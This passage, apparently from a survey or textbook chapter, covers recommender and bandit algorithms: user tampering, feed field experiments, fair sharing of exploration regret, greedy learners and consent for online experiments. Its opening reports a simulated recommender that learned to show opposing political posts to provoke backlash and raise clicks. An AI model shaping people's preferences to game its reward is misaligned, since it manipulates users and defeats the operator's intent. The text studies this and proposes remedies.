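The key assumption is that users react against posts from the other side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way.

The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks, and in the second half it showed posts from the user's own side. It did the same with four kinds of user that were absent from training. The backlash rule didn't apply to centrists, and their recommendations followed their initial tastes.

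A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the click probability by exactly 1.1. The strong left user would click on 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If the recommender starts with seven right-wing posts, it gets 0.7 clicks from them on average, but the click probability for left-wing posts rises to 0.75. The other 23 posts then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. Without the backlash, each right-wing post would lower the total by 0.3 clicks.

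The result therefore depends on how people react to opposing views, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their rule on research in which exposure to such views increased polarisation, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that large field experiments have found both increases and decreases. As in Åslund and Lomuscio's toy recommender, polarisation is possible in the simulation because the researchers built it in. The simulated users also never leave, never hear from anyone else and never drift back to their earlier views.

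The simulation is better evidence about the learner. A simple policy that chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most-clicked source got about as many clicks as the tampering strategy. A platform might therefore lose few clicks by giving up tampering, but it would have to do so on purpose, because training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

### Remedies, and influence that people want

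One remedy is to charge the learner for changing preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who model users' preferences explicitly and revise the learner's objective to penalise shifts. In its simplest form, such an objective is

clicks − λ × (distance between users' preferences under the policy and under a baseline),

where λ sets the price of a change. In the football example, pushing football gains 8 clicks per browser and turns half of them into fans. A penalty of 20 clicks per new fan costs 10 clicks per browser on average, so pushing football no longer pays.

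But the penalty would be the same if the ranker had introduced half the browsers to a language course they were glad to find. People use recommenders partly to discover new interests. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about a system that warns drivers of collisions. Its purpose is to prevent the crashes it predicts, and doing so changes its own data.

Users' tastes also change independently of the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding the recommender by how a user would have reacted according to an initial model of their tastes. This removes the incentive to tamper with those tastes, but someone who later takes up politics on their own would keep getting the old recommendations. A penalty for changing users' tastes can avoid this problem by counting only changes beyond a baseline. The operator then has to choose the baseline, which is as hard as defining "doing nothing"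 when measuring side effects.

Another approach is to remove the reward for changing people without rewarding the learner for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues stress this difference because a system rewarded for preserving opinions could gain by withholding a good argument. Their method, context swapping, rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up clicks to change its users soon moves on, so another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping worked in their simple games but not in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to arrange among users of one social network.

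A platform could instead limit how quickly upsetting material spreads. In *Risk-aware Flow Tuning for Collective Emotion in Social Media*, Wang, Hill and Herrmann (2026) simulated a learner that can slow the spread of posts and mix in more positive or corrective ones, while keeping engagement above a set minimum. In tests based on Twitter data about COVID-19 and mpox, this lowered peaks in negative exposure and modestly reduced engagement, compared with ranking for engagement alone. The researchers assumed that negative posts lower people's mood and corrective ones raise it, so it is still unclear how much real users would benefit.

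### Field experiments on feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether feeds change political attitudes by replacing the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), political content changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Related studies of like-minded sources and reshared posts on Meta's platforms found no effect on attitudes either.

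Piccardi and colleagues made a more targeted change. They recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024 and reordered their feeds with a browser extension. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Feeds stayed normal for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

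Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate each change to about three years of the trend in American polarisation. Both intervals come close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

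Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranker in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the ranked feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The table gives these effects in standard deviations.

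| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on everything measured except partisanship, where the effect was zero, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. To check, they looked at the posts participants would see in a chronological feed after the experiment. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one.

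This is a plausible explanation for the null result at Meta, whose users had been on ranked feeds before the experiment began. Another is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference, but it cannot account for unmeasured traits.

The X experiments support the claim that a feed can change people's attitudes. For user tampering, the change must also raise the reward, and the learner must learn that it does. The evidence for those two steps still comes mostly from simulations. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and that reordering had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Switching on X's algorithm did increase engagement, but that could be because the posts were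 more entertaining, regardless of any effect on people's political attitudes.

### What a test on individual users can miss

All these experiments changed only the feeds of individual users. The people Piccardi's participants followed kept posting as before. If X showed hostile posts less often to everyone, the people who write them might post fewer, or might post more to win back an audience.

A test on individual users would miss this spillover because treated and untreated users read the same authors. The Airbnb test that randomised single listings also missed spillover. Comparing the two groups of users also cannot detect a shift that happened before the test and affected both equally.

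Average attitudes can hide a shift as well. If half the population moves 5 points to the left and half moves 5 points to the right, the average stays the same. The strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would have roughly this effect on a balanced population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power* that avoids the problem by averaging the size of each person's change:

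P = max over f of (1/n) Σᵤ E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ].

Here z(u) is person u's data under the present system, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm made change f, and dist is the distance between the two. In the example, P is at least 5, although the average change is zero. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change, but researchers can at least check whether attitudes are more spread out in the treated group.

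To detect a population-wide shift, a platform could randomise whole countries or communities, as in the experiment that Brennan and colleagues analysed, and survey people's attitudes outside the app. The test would have to last long enough for people to change what they post. A two-stage design would also show whether untreated people change when those around them are treated.

The surveys should include people who have left. In the football example, the click rate rises from 45 to 50 percent when half the browsers leave. If the platform still counts all 2,000 original users, with a click rate of zero for those who left, the overall rate falls to 37.5 percent.

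## Who bears the cost of exploration

Total regret can hide who bears a loss. If a health programme loses 1,000 weeks of engagement while it learns which mothers benefit from a call, the total is the same whether the districts share that loss or one district bears all of it.

### Group regret

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, split regret by group. For a group g, it is

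R_g(T) = E Σₜ 1{gₜ = g} · [ μ(aₜ*) − μ(aₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here gₜ is the group of the person who arrives in round t, and 1{gₜ = g} is 1 if that person belongs to g and 0 otherwise. μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the learner's action, and μ(aₜ*) is the average reward of the best action available to that person. The group regrets add up to the total regret.

Group regret measures how much worse a group does because the learner is still learning. It leaves out any disadvantage that would remain if the learner already knew everything. Each group is compared with its own best option, so a group with only poor options can have zero regret.

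### Free riding

An agent can explore less by observing another agent that explores. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) illustrates this with restaurant reviews. A diner who learns only from her own meals has to keep returning to restaurants that look worse, in case her earlier meals there were unluckily bad. Her regret, the total loss from eating at worse restaurants, must grow at least in proportion to log t over t meals. A second diner who can see her choices and ratings can keep his regret below a fixed number, however many meals he eats.

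The proof divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, the observer picks the restaurant with the best ratings so far and stays with it. Suppose that, as ratings accumulate, his chance of picking the wrong restaurant falls to a quarter of its previous value each period. His expected number of bad meals then halves from one period to the next. If it starts at 1, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2. The proof requires the first diner to try every restaurant more than (2/Δ²) log t times on average, where Δ is the gap between the best restaurant and the next best.

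The second diner may not need the first diner's ratings. A standard learning method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", adds a margin to each option's average so far and picks the option with the highest total. An option's margin shrinks the more it is tried. If the first diner uses UCB, the second can go wherever the first has gone most often.

Copying works only if the two diners like the same things. If a neighbour stops going to a noisy restaurant, an observer who doesn't know whether she likes noise learns nothing about whether he would enjoy it. Jung and colleagues prove that, when tastes differ, an observer may need to know both the others' tastes and their ratings to keep his regret growing more slowly than log t. Their positive result also requires his tastes to be a mixture of the others', with small weights. A group whose needs are unlike anybody else's may therefore have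 to run its own trials.

Diners decide for themselves whether to try something new, but when one policy serves everybody, the operator decides who tests what. People may then be free riding on other people's tests, or bearing the burden of tests that help others, without knowing it.

### Two bridges

A group can also do worse because others are present. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical route planner that sends drivers to one destination over two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge and 5 percent can use either. The planner can therefore choose between bridges for only one driver in 400.

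The planner uses a version of UCB. When the majority is also driving, it records 20 times as many forced trips over the top bridge as over the bottom one. The bottom bridge therefore has the larger margin for uncertainty, so the planner tends to send drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge. If it served only the minority, most of its records would come from the bottom bridge, and it would send drivers who have a choice over the top one.

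Now suppose the top bridge is better by 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. A planner that serves the minority alone usually chooses correctly, and minority regret stays below a constant. With the majority present, minority regret grows in proportion to √T. If the bottom bridge is better, the results swap, so the majority's presence helps the minority by just as much.

The two groups have no conflict of interest here, since taking the better bridge whenever possible is best for everyone. The harm comes entirely from which bridge the planner still treats as uncertain.

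A cleverer planner can't get the good result in both cases. Detecting a difference of 1/√T takes on the order of T trips, as many as there are drivers, so the planner can't reliably tell which bridge is better. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if the two cases are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T. This holds even if the algorithm ignores the majority's data, so serving the groups separately doesn't protect the minority either.

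The loss is small in absolute terms. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and each wrong choice of bridge loses 0.001 on a scale where a typical trip is worth 0.5. The minority's regret is therefore at most about 2.5, or at most about 25 with 100 million drivers.

Baek and Farias object that the example depends on a fixed horizon, because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers rises. If the gap instead stays at 0.001 while the service keeps running, the majority can only help the minority in the long run. Drivers without a choice keep supplying data about both bridges, so the planner eventually sends everyone the right way, and the minority's regret becomes negligible compared with log T. Without the majority, the minority would still incur regret of order log T if the bottom bridge were better, because only its own few drivers with a choice could test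 the top one.

The long run may be very long, because telling apart bridges that differ by 0.001 takes on the order of a million trips over each. The bottom bridge carries less than 5 percent of forced traffic, so more than 20 million drivers would have to pass first. The objection is convincing for a large, stable service. It is less convincing for a planner whose roads change every few months, because the early losses that the limit ignores may be the only losses.

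### Why one group ends up testing for both

Baek and Farias give a simpler example in which the unfairness does not fade with time. Two groups of patients, A and B, arrive equally often. Everyone can have treatment 1, which has an illustrative average benefit of 0.4. Patients in A can instead have treatment 2, and patients in B can instead have treatment 3, with illustrative average benefits of 0.5 and 0.9. Treatment 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the learner has to find that out.

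In their model, the variance in results between patients is 1. To rule out treatment 1 when the alternative is better by Δ, a learner must try it about (2/Δ²) log T times. For group A, Δ is 0.1, so the learner needs about 200 log T trials, each of which adds 0.1 to the group's regret. For group B, Δ is 0.5, so the learner needs only about 8 log T trials, but each adds 0.5. If a separate learner served each group, regret would be about 20 log T for A and 4 log T for B.

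If the groups share their data, 200 log T trials are enough for both. Moving one of those trials from A to B adds 0.4 to total regret, so total regret is lowest when all the trials are done on A. A's regret is then 20 log T, the same as if it had learned alone, and B's is negligible. With a million patients, log T is about 13.8, so A has roughly 2,760 trials and loses 276 units of benefit, while B avoids losing the 55 units it would have lost alone.

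Nobody has to program this outcome. UCB gives treatment 1 a score of approximately

average so far + √(2 log t / N),

where N is the number of times the learner has tried it. With an average of 0.4, the score is above 0.5 whenever N is less than 200 log t, and the next patient from A gets treatment 1. For a patient from B to get it, the score would have to exceed 0.9, which requires N to be less than 8 log t. The trials on A keep N far above that level, so after the first few rounds B almost never takes part.

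Baek and Farias prove that under every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, a group gains nothing from sharing data if its best option is worse than every other group's. That group, the most disadvantaged in this sense, tests inferior options for every other group that shares them.

The conflict disappears if treatment 1 is the best choice for A. Patients in A then receive it as their normal care, and B learns about it without making anyone worse off.

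The theorem is about the limit as T grows, but the pattern can appear early. In a simulation with averages of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, group B's regret under UCB hardly rose after about the first 200 of 3,000 rounds, while group A's kept growing.

### Bargaining over regret

To decide what would be fairer, Baek and Farias treat the groups as parties to a negotiation. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail. Here it is the regret each group would have if the best possible learner served it alone, which is 20 log T for A and 4 log T for B. A group's gain is how much sharing reduces its regret below that level.

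In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed four conditions, or axioms, that a fair agreement should meet:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Invariance to scale: changing the units or the zero point in which one party measures its benefit does not change the agreement.
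- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if an option that the parties did not choose becomes unavailable, they still choose the same agreement.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four, which is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains. In the example, let x be the share of the 200 log T trials that B does. Leaving out the common factor log T, A's gain is 20 − 20(1 − x) = 20x, and B's is 4 − 100x. The rule is to

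maximise log(20x) + log(4 − 100x).

The maximum is at x = 0.02, so B does 2 percent of the trials. A gains 0.4 and B gains 2. Each group gets half the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

If B does no trials, A's gain is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Policies that minimise total regret are "arbitrarily unfair" in this sense.

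The average benefits aren't known in advance, so the learner can't calculate x at the start. Baek and Farias adapt UCB to estimate each group's fair share of the trials as the trials proceed. When UCB selects a treatment for another trial, the next patient gets it only if their group has done less than its share so far. Otherwise the patient gets the treatment that looks best. Baek and Farias prove that this method reaches the Nash solution in the long run.

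### What fairness costs

In the example, total regret rises from 20 to 21.6 times log T. Baek and Farias define the *price of fairness* as the share of the total gain that the fair rule gives up. The total gain falls from 4 to 2.4, so the price is 40 percent. With G groups, they prove that it is at most

1 − r(2√G − 1)/G,

where r is the smallest of the groups' maximum gains divided by the largest. If those maxima are equal, the limit is 25 percent for four groups and 81 percent for 100. In the example r is 0.8/4 = 0.2, which gives a weak limit of 82 percent. A separate result lowers it to 50 percent when every option is open either to all groups or to only one, as it is here.

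Typical prices may be much lower. When the researchers generated random sets of options, the median price fell from 7.3 percent with three groups to 1.5 percent with 50. In cases they designed to be lopsided, it rose from 33 to 52 percent.

They also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious harm at the wrong dose. The best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Records of 5,700 patients gave the dose that doctors had settled on by trial and error. The simulated learner chose a low, medium or high dose based on characteristics such as age, weight and two genes. The table gives regret in multiples of log T for the three race groups in the data, which the researchers label A, B and C.

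| | Race group A | Race group B | Race group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Minimising total regret left race group C with 90 percent of the regret and a gain of only 7.6 from sharing data. The Nash solution raised group C's gain to 24.6 and increased total regret by 1 percent. Most of the difference came from group B, whose gain fell from 69.2 to 49.4.

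The results differ when the same patients are divided by age. Under the lowest-regret policy, patients under 70 had a regret of 151.6 and older patients 23.2. The Nash solution changed these to 149.3 and 29.3. An operator who balances the burden by race may therefore leave it uneven by age, and the method provides no way to choose the groups.

The researchers calculated these figures from long-run formulas, using the true effect of each dose as given by a model fitted to the records. No clinic has dosed patients this way. The figures are good evidence that an operator can sometimes shift the burden with little overall loss, but weaker evidence of how much a real programme would shift in its first year.

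### Other ways to divide the trials

The example with averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 can also show what other rules would do. All regrets are given as multiples of log T.

| Rule | B's share of the trials | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | – | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Lowest total regret | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash solution | 2% | 19.6 | 2 | 21.6 |
| Equal gains | 3.3% | 19.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
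| Lowest maximum regret | 16.7% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Equal chance of a trial | 50% | 10 | 50 | 60 |

A utilitarian operator minimises total regret. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. Its algorithm sets the same limit on each group's expected loss from exploration in a round, and spreads the trials as widely as that limit allows. Each trial adds five times as much regret for group B as for group A, so B does a fifth as many trials. Both groups end up with a regret of 16.7 log T, which for B is more than four times what it would have had alone.

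The rule works better when groups have the same options. Blanchard and Goyal show that if G groups share all K options, the worst-off group's regret falls from order √(KT) to order √(KT/G) in the worst case, so sharing among four groups halves it. Sharing data doesn't help if the groups have no options in common.

Other researchers limit *envy*, the largest difference in total reward between any two users. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) models people who use a service repeatedly, such as commuters with a navigation app. Each road's quality changes from day to day but stays the same within a morning. Suppose two roads have rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The app sends the first commuter down road 1, for an average reward of 1/2. If the result is at least 1/2, it sends the second commuter the same way, and otherwise it tries road 2. The second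 commuter's average reward is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

If the same person always leaves first, she falls behind by an average of 125 after 1,000 mornings. If the order is random, the typical gap is about 9, and it grows with the square root of the number of days. The app can do better by nudging whoever is ahead to set out earlier. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that expected envy then stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of days. They also design an algorithm, for rewards like these, that never lets envy exceed a chosen cap. With a cap of 1, the algorithm keeps almost half of the extra benefit that learning could bring over a rule that allows no envy.

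Their model assumes that all users have the same options. A cap on differences in reward between groups A and B would do harm. Once learning is over, patients in B average 0.9 and patients in A average 0.5. To close the gap, the operator would have to give B the inferior treatment 80 percent of the time, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Nobody in A would benefit. A limit on envy is more useful for dividing the trials among patients within A.

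Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, also compare individuals, but in their model each person comes only once. They replace the average reward with a geometric mean, which falls when rewards are unequal:

Nash regret = μ* − ( Πₜ E[μ(aₜ)] )^(1/T).

Suppose the best option is worth 0.8 and a poor one 0.2, and the learner has to try the poor one on 10 of 100 people. If it picks the ten in advance, the geometric mean of people's expected rewards is 0.696, so Nash regret is 0.8 − 0.696 = 0.104. If it instead gives everyone a 10 percent chance of getting the poor option, each person's expected reward is 0.74 and Nash regret is 0.06. Ten people still get the poor option on average, so the lottery counts as fairer only because the formula uses expected rewards calculated before the draw.

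The same researchers study a family of measures that give increasing weight to whoever does worst. At the extreme, where only the worst-off person counts, regret can't shrink to zero. If two untested options are worth 0.8 and 0.2, a learner that has no idea which is which can offer its first user an expected reward of only 0.5. That user's expected loss of 0.3 remains no matter how many people come later.

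### What to equalise

The rules in the table equalise different things. An equal chance of a trial is easy to explain, and the operator doesn't have to measure anyone's loss. In the example, however, a trial with a loss of 0.1 counts the same as one with a loss of 0.5, and total regret triples. An equal chance makes more sense when a trial causes everyone about the same loss, or when the possible harm is so severe that people would not accept an average as a fair measure of it.

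Equalising regret takes the loss from each trial into account, but it leaves B far worse off than if A had never joined, so B's patients could reasonably ask for a programme of their own. Under the lowest-total rule, the Nash solution and equal gains, neither group does worse than it would alone.

Leaving no group worse off for having shared its data seems a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle what is fair. Under the Nash solution, group A still bears 91 percent of the regret, because its two treatments are so hard to tell apart that it would have needed most of the trials anyway. The disagreement point takes that weak position as given. Baek and Farias regard unequal access to good options as a separate problem, because it would remain even if the learner knew everything. That is true, but if A has poor treatments because earlier research neglected people like those in A, a rule that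 starts from what A could achieve alone preserves the effects of that neglect.

Group size also matters, although the long-run formulas leave it out. Under the lowest-regret policy, group A faces about 2,760 trials whether it makes up half of a million patients or 1 percent of them. That is one trial for every 181 patients in a group of 500,000, but more than one for every four in a group of 10,000. An operator who compares only group totals would miss this difference, and so should also calculate the average loss per person.

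### When nobody has to explore on purpose

A greedy learner gives each person the option it expects to be best for them. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) points out that exploration burdens present users mainly for the benefit of future ones, so avoiding it would remove much of the problem of how to share that burden. But a greedy learner can get stuck on a worse option, like the greedy algorithm that never showed the better video again after one viewer gave up on it.

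They work out when a greedy learner gets stuck on the worse option. In the video example, the learner eventually finds that 20 percent of viewers finish video B. That is consistent with only 10 percent finishing video A, so the learner has no reason to go back to A. They call such a false but consistent picture a *decoy*. If the platform knew that the two rates add up to 100 percent, it could infer that 80 percent would finish A, and the learner would switch.

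The researchers prove that, for any finite set of possible reward patterns, the greedy learner's regret grows no faster than log T if there is no decoy. If there is one, some starting data give the learner a positive chance of getting stuck permanently, and its expected regret grows in proportion to T. Problems without a decoy are also easy for almost any sensible algorithm. The researchers find that decoys usually exist in most of the standard problems without information about individual users.

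Differences between people can replace deliberate exploration. Suppose a patient's weight is x units above or below average, and two doses have average benefits of β₁x and β₂x compared with standard care. A greedy learner gives patients of above-average weight the dose with the higher estimated β and patients of below-average weight the other dose. Even if its estimates are in the wrong order, it keeps using both doses, and the new results correct the mistake. If every patient had the same above-average weight, the learner could drop the better dose after a few bad results and never return to it.

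Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two options and enough variety of this kind, a greedy learner's regret grows at the slowest possible rate. They recommend greedy learners where exploration is costly or unethical, as it can be in medicine.

Raghavan and colleagues extend the idea to groups. They assume that rewards depend linearly on the features of each person and option, and that these features contain some random variation. If a new patient's features for a treatment lie exactly halfway between those of two earlier cases, the average of their results has the right mean but only half the variance of a single result. Adding random noise to make up the difference gives it the same distribution as the result of a fresh trial. A varied set of ordinary cases can therefore replace the experiments that another algorithm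 would have run.

The two bridges lack this, since trips over one reveal nothing about the other. With enough variation, a greedy learner that serves everyone has a minority regret close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, whether that algorithm served the whole population or only the minority. The majority's presence therefore does the minority almost no harm.

"Close" here allows for a multiplying factor that grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the size of the random variation, so halving the variation makes the factor four times as large. The guarantee is also an average over the reward patterns allowed by the learner's initial assumptions, and it assumes the same linear formula holds for both groups. If a drug works differently in the minority for reasons that the recorded features don't capture, the majority's data could still mislead the learner.

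*RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that the promising results for learning without exploration are limited to linear rewards, highly varied contexts and environments that do not change. A feed ranker that changes its users' tastes violates the last condition. The paper adds that an operator can't easily check whether its users are varied enough. For operators who are unsure, Bastani and colleagues propose starting with a greedy policy and exploring only when the data show it is necessary. Their method reaches the best possible rate even without enough variety, but once it starts to explore, the operator again has to decide whom to experiment on.

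## Consent and the choice of whom to test on

A learner that explores on purpose tries uncertain options on people who mostly don't know about it. A doctor who did this would normally need permission from an ethics committee and each patient, but a shop or video platform normally needs neither. Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist, has argued that people should be less troubled by such experiments than they are, because companies also change their products for everybody without asking, and hardly anyone complains.

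### The argument for testing

Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, points out that only a few kinds of innovation, such as new drugs, need evidence of safety before launch, and that requiring it for most others would not be feasible. She therefore thinks companies should keep testing what they do. She calls the mistake of finding a random test of two versions more suspect than giving everyone one version untested the "A/B illusion".

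The fuller version in Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, runs roughly as follows:

- The operator could acceptably give policy A to everyone without asking, and could do the same with policy B.
- Nobody knows which of the two is better.
- Each person in a test gets either A or B, just as they would in a full rollout.
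- What A does to one person doesn't depend on what other people get. (This assumption is implicit.)
- A test shows which policy is better, and an untested rollout doesn't.

It follows that a test treats its participants no worse than an untested rollout would, and people who come later gain from it.

Suppose one of two blood pressure drugs works for 60 percent of patients and the other for 40 percent, but nobody knows which is which. If a clinic guesses and gives 1,000 patients the same drug, it helps either 600 or 400 of them, an average of 500. If it gives each drug to a random half, it helps about 500 and avoids the risk of helping only 400. Each patient has a 50 percent chance of being helped either way, but the test also shows the clinic which drug works better, so it can expect to help 600 of the next 1,000 patients.

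Meyer and colleagues give the example of Pearson Education, which drew criticism for randomly assigning schools to software with or without encouraging messages. Nobody had objected to the earlier version, which had no messages. In the test, students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that followed its instincts might have given everyone the worse version. The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, an extract from an op-ed by Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris, makes a similar point about Facebook, which launched when nobody knew how it would affect people's moods.

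### Whether people object to tests as such

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 survey experiments with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had a list of the precautions printed on all doctors' badges, some that the director put the list on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the randomized test 2.74. The researchers found the same pattern among healthcare professionals and in six of seven non-medical scenarios.

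In the four experiments whose written comments were classified, 18 percent of people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1 percent of people who read about a rollout made this complaint, although the rollout didn't involve consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that the comparison is unfair. Imagine that 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent are allergic to peanuts. Then 30 percent object to each of two desserts, but 60 percent object to a test that serves one or the other at random. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by estimating how people would have rated the policy they liked less. That policy averaged 3.44 and the test 3.48, so the apparent dislike of testing disappeared. (The dessert test would still make only 15 + 15 = 30 percent of people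 ill, the same as serving either dessert to everybody. More people have a reason to object, but no more come to harm.)

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked the same 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below the policy they liked less. About a quarter called the test inappropriate without objecting to either policy. Still, 37 percent ranked the test best of the three options, while 44 percent ranked it worst.

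Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reports that seven further replications with 5,200 people provided insufficient evidence of a general dislike of experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the one direct replication did reproduce the effect, and that the other six changed too many details at once to show why the effect disappeared. Most likely, a sizeable minority dislikes some tests even when they would accept either of the policies being compared, and the wording of the scenario affects responses a good deal. These findings do not settle whether people are right to object.

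### Uncertainty doesn't last

The argument for testing is strongest at the start of an experiment, when nobody knows which policy is better, and it weakens as results reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the better of two drugs helps 60 percent of patients and the other helps 40 percent, and the results so far put the probability that drug A is better at 80 percent. A patient who gets A then has a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 percent chance of being helped, and a patient who gets B has a 44 percent chance. An operator who had to choose one drug for everyone would choose A, so the comparison with an untested rollout no longer justifies giving anyone B.

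From then on, giving a patient B is exploration, and it has to be justified by how it will help other people. That may be a good reason, but it raises the problem of dividing regret fairly, which Meyer's argument was supposed to avoid.

Uncertainty about which option is better on average also isn't enough to justify assigning people at random if they care about different things. Meyer and colleagues mention the trial that compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if doctors don't know which operation is more effective, a woman may strongly prefer one and so have good reason to refuse random assignment.

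### Who would otherwise get the policy

A test leaves people's exposure unchanged only if the operator would otherwise have rolled the agent out to them. If the operator would otherwise have left things as they were, the test adds a risk. If a company always tests in one place and launches only the successes elsewhere, the people in that place bear the harm from failures for everyone else.

People can also see an untested rollout, an advantage that the argument leaves out. If a supermarket raises the price of eggs for everybody, its customers can discuss the increase and rivals can undercut it. If it raises the price for a random fifth of its customers, each of them sees a single price and may never learn that others pay less.

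A more basic problem is that spillovers can leave some people worse off during a test than they would be under either policy being compared. In the earlier fee example, flats whose fee rises in a half-and-half test get fewer bookings than if every fee had risen, because guests switch to the cheaper ones. Swapping the two groups afterwards, as Airbnb did, reduces the unfairness, but an operator can't always do that. A host who went out of business during the test would gain nothing from the swap.

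### Why individual consent isn't enough

Testing only on people who agree may not protect everyone, because a test can also harm people who aren't in it. In the French job-counselling experiment, graduates who weren't offered counselling seem to have lost jobs to those who were. The agencies could ask for consent from the graduates they offered counselling, but the others couldn't refuse to compete with those who accepted.

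The operator could instead ask everyone who might be affected, but this gives each person a veto. If each of 100 people has an independent 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is only 37 percent. For 1,000 people it is about 0.004 percent. The operator also often can't list these people in advance, because one purpose of the test is to find out how far the effects spread.

A more practical option is permission from someone who represents the group, such as a local council or the moderators of an online forum. This is weaker than individual consent, because a representative can agree to a test that harms a member who would have refused, but it gives someone outside the organisation the power to say no.

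### Facebook's test of emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English, picking them at random by user ID. It hid some of their friends' posts, choosing ones with positive words for one group and ones with negative words for another. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Facebook didn't tell any of these people about the experiment. It measured how often they used emotional words in their own posts, and people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand.

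Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. They argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they signed up. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. Facebook promised stricter internal review of its research.

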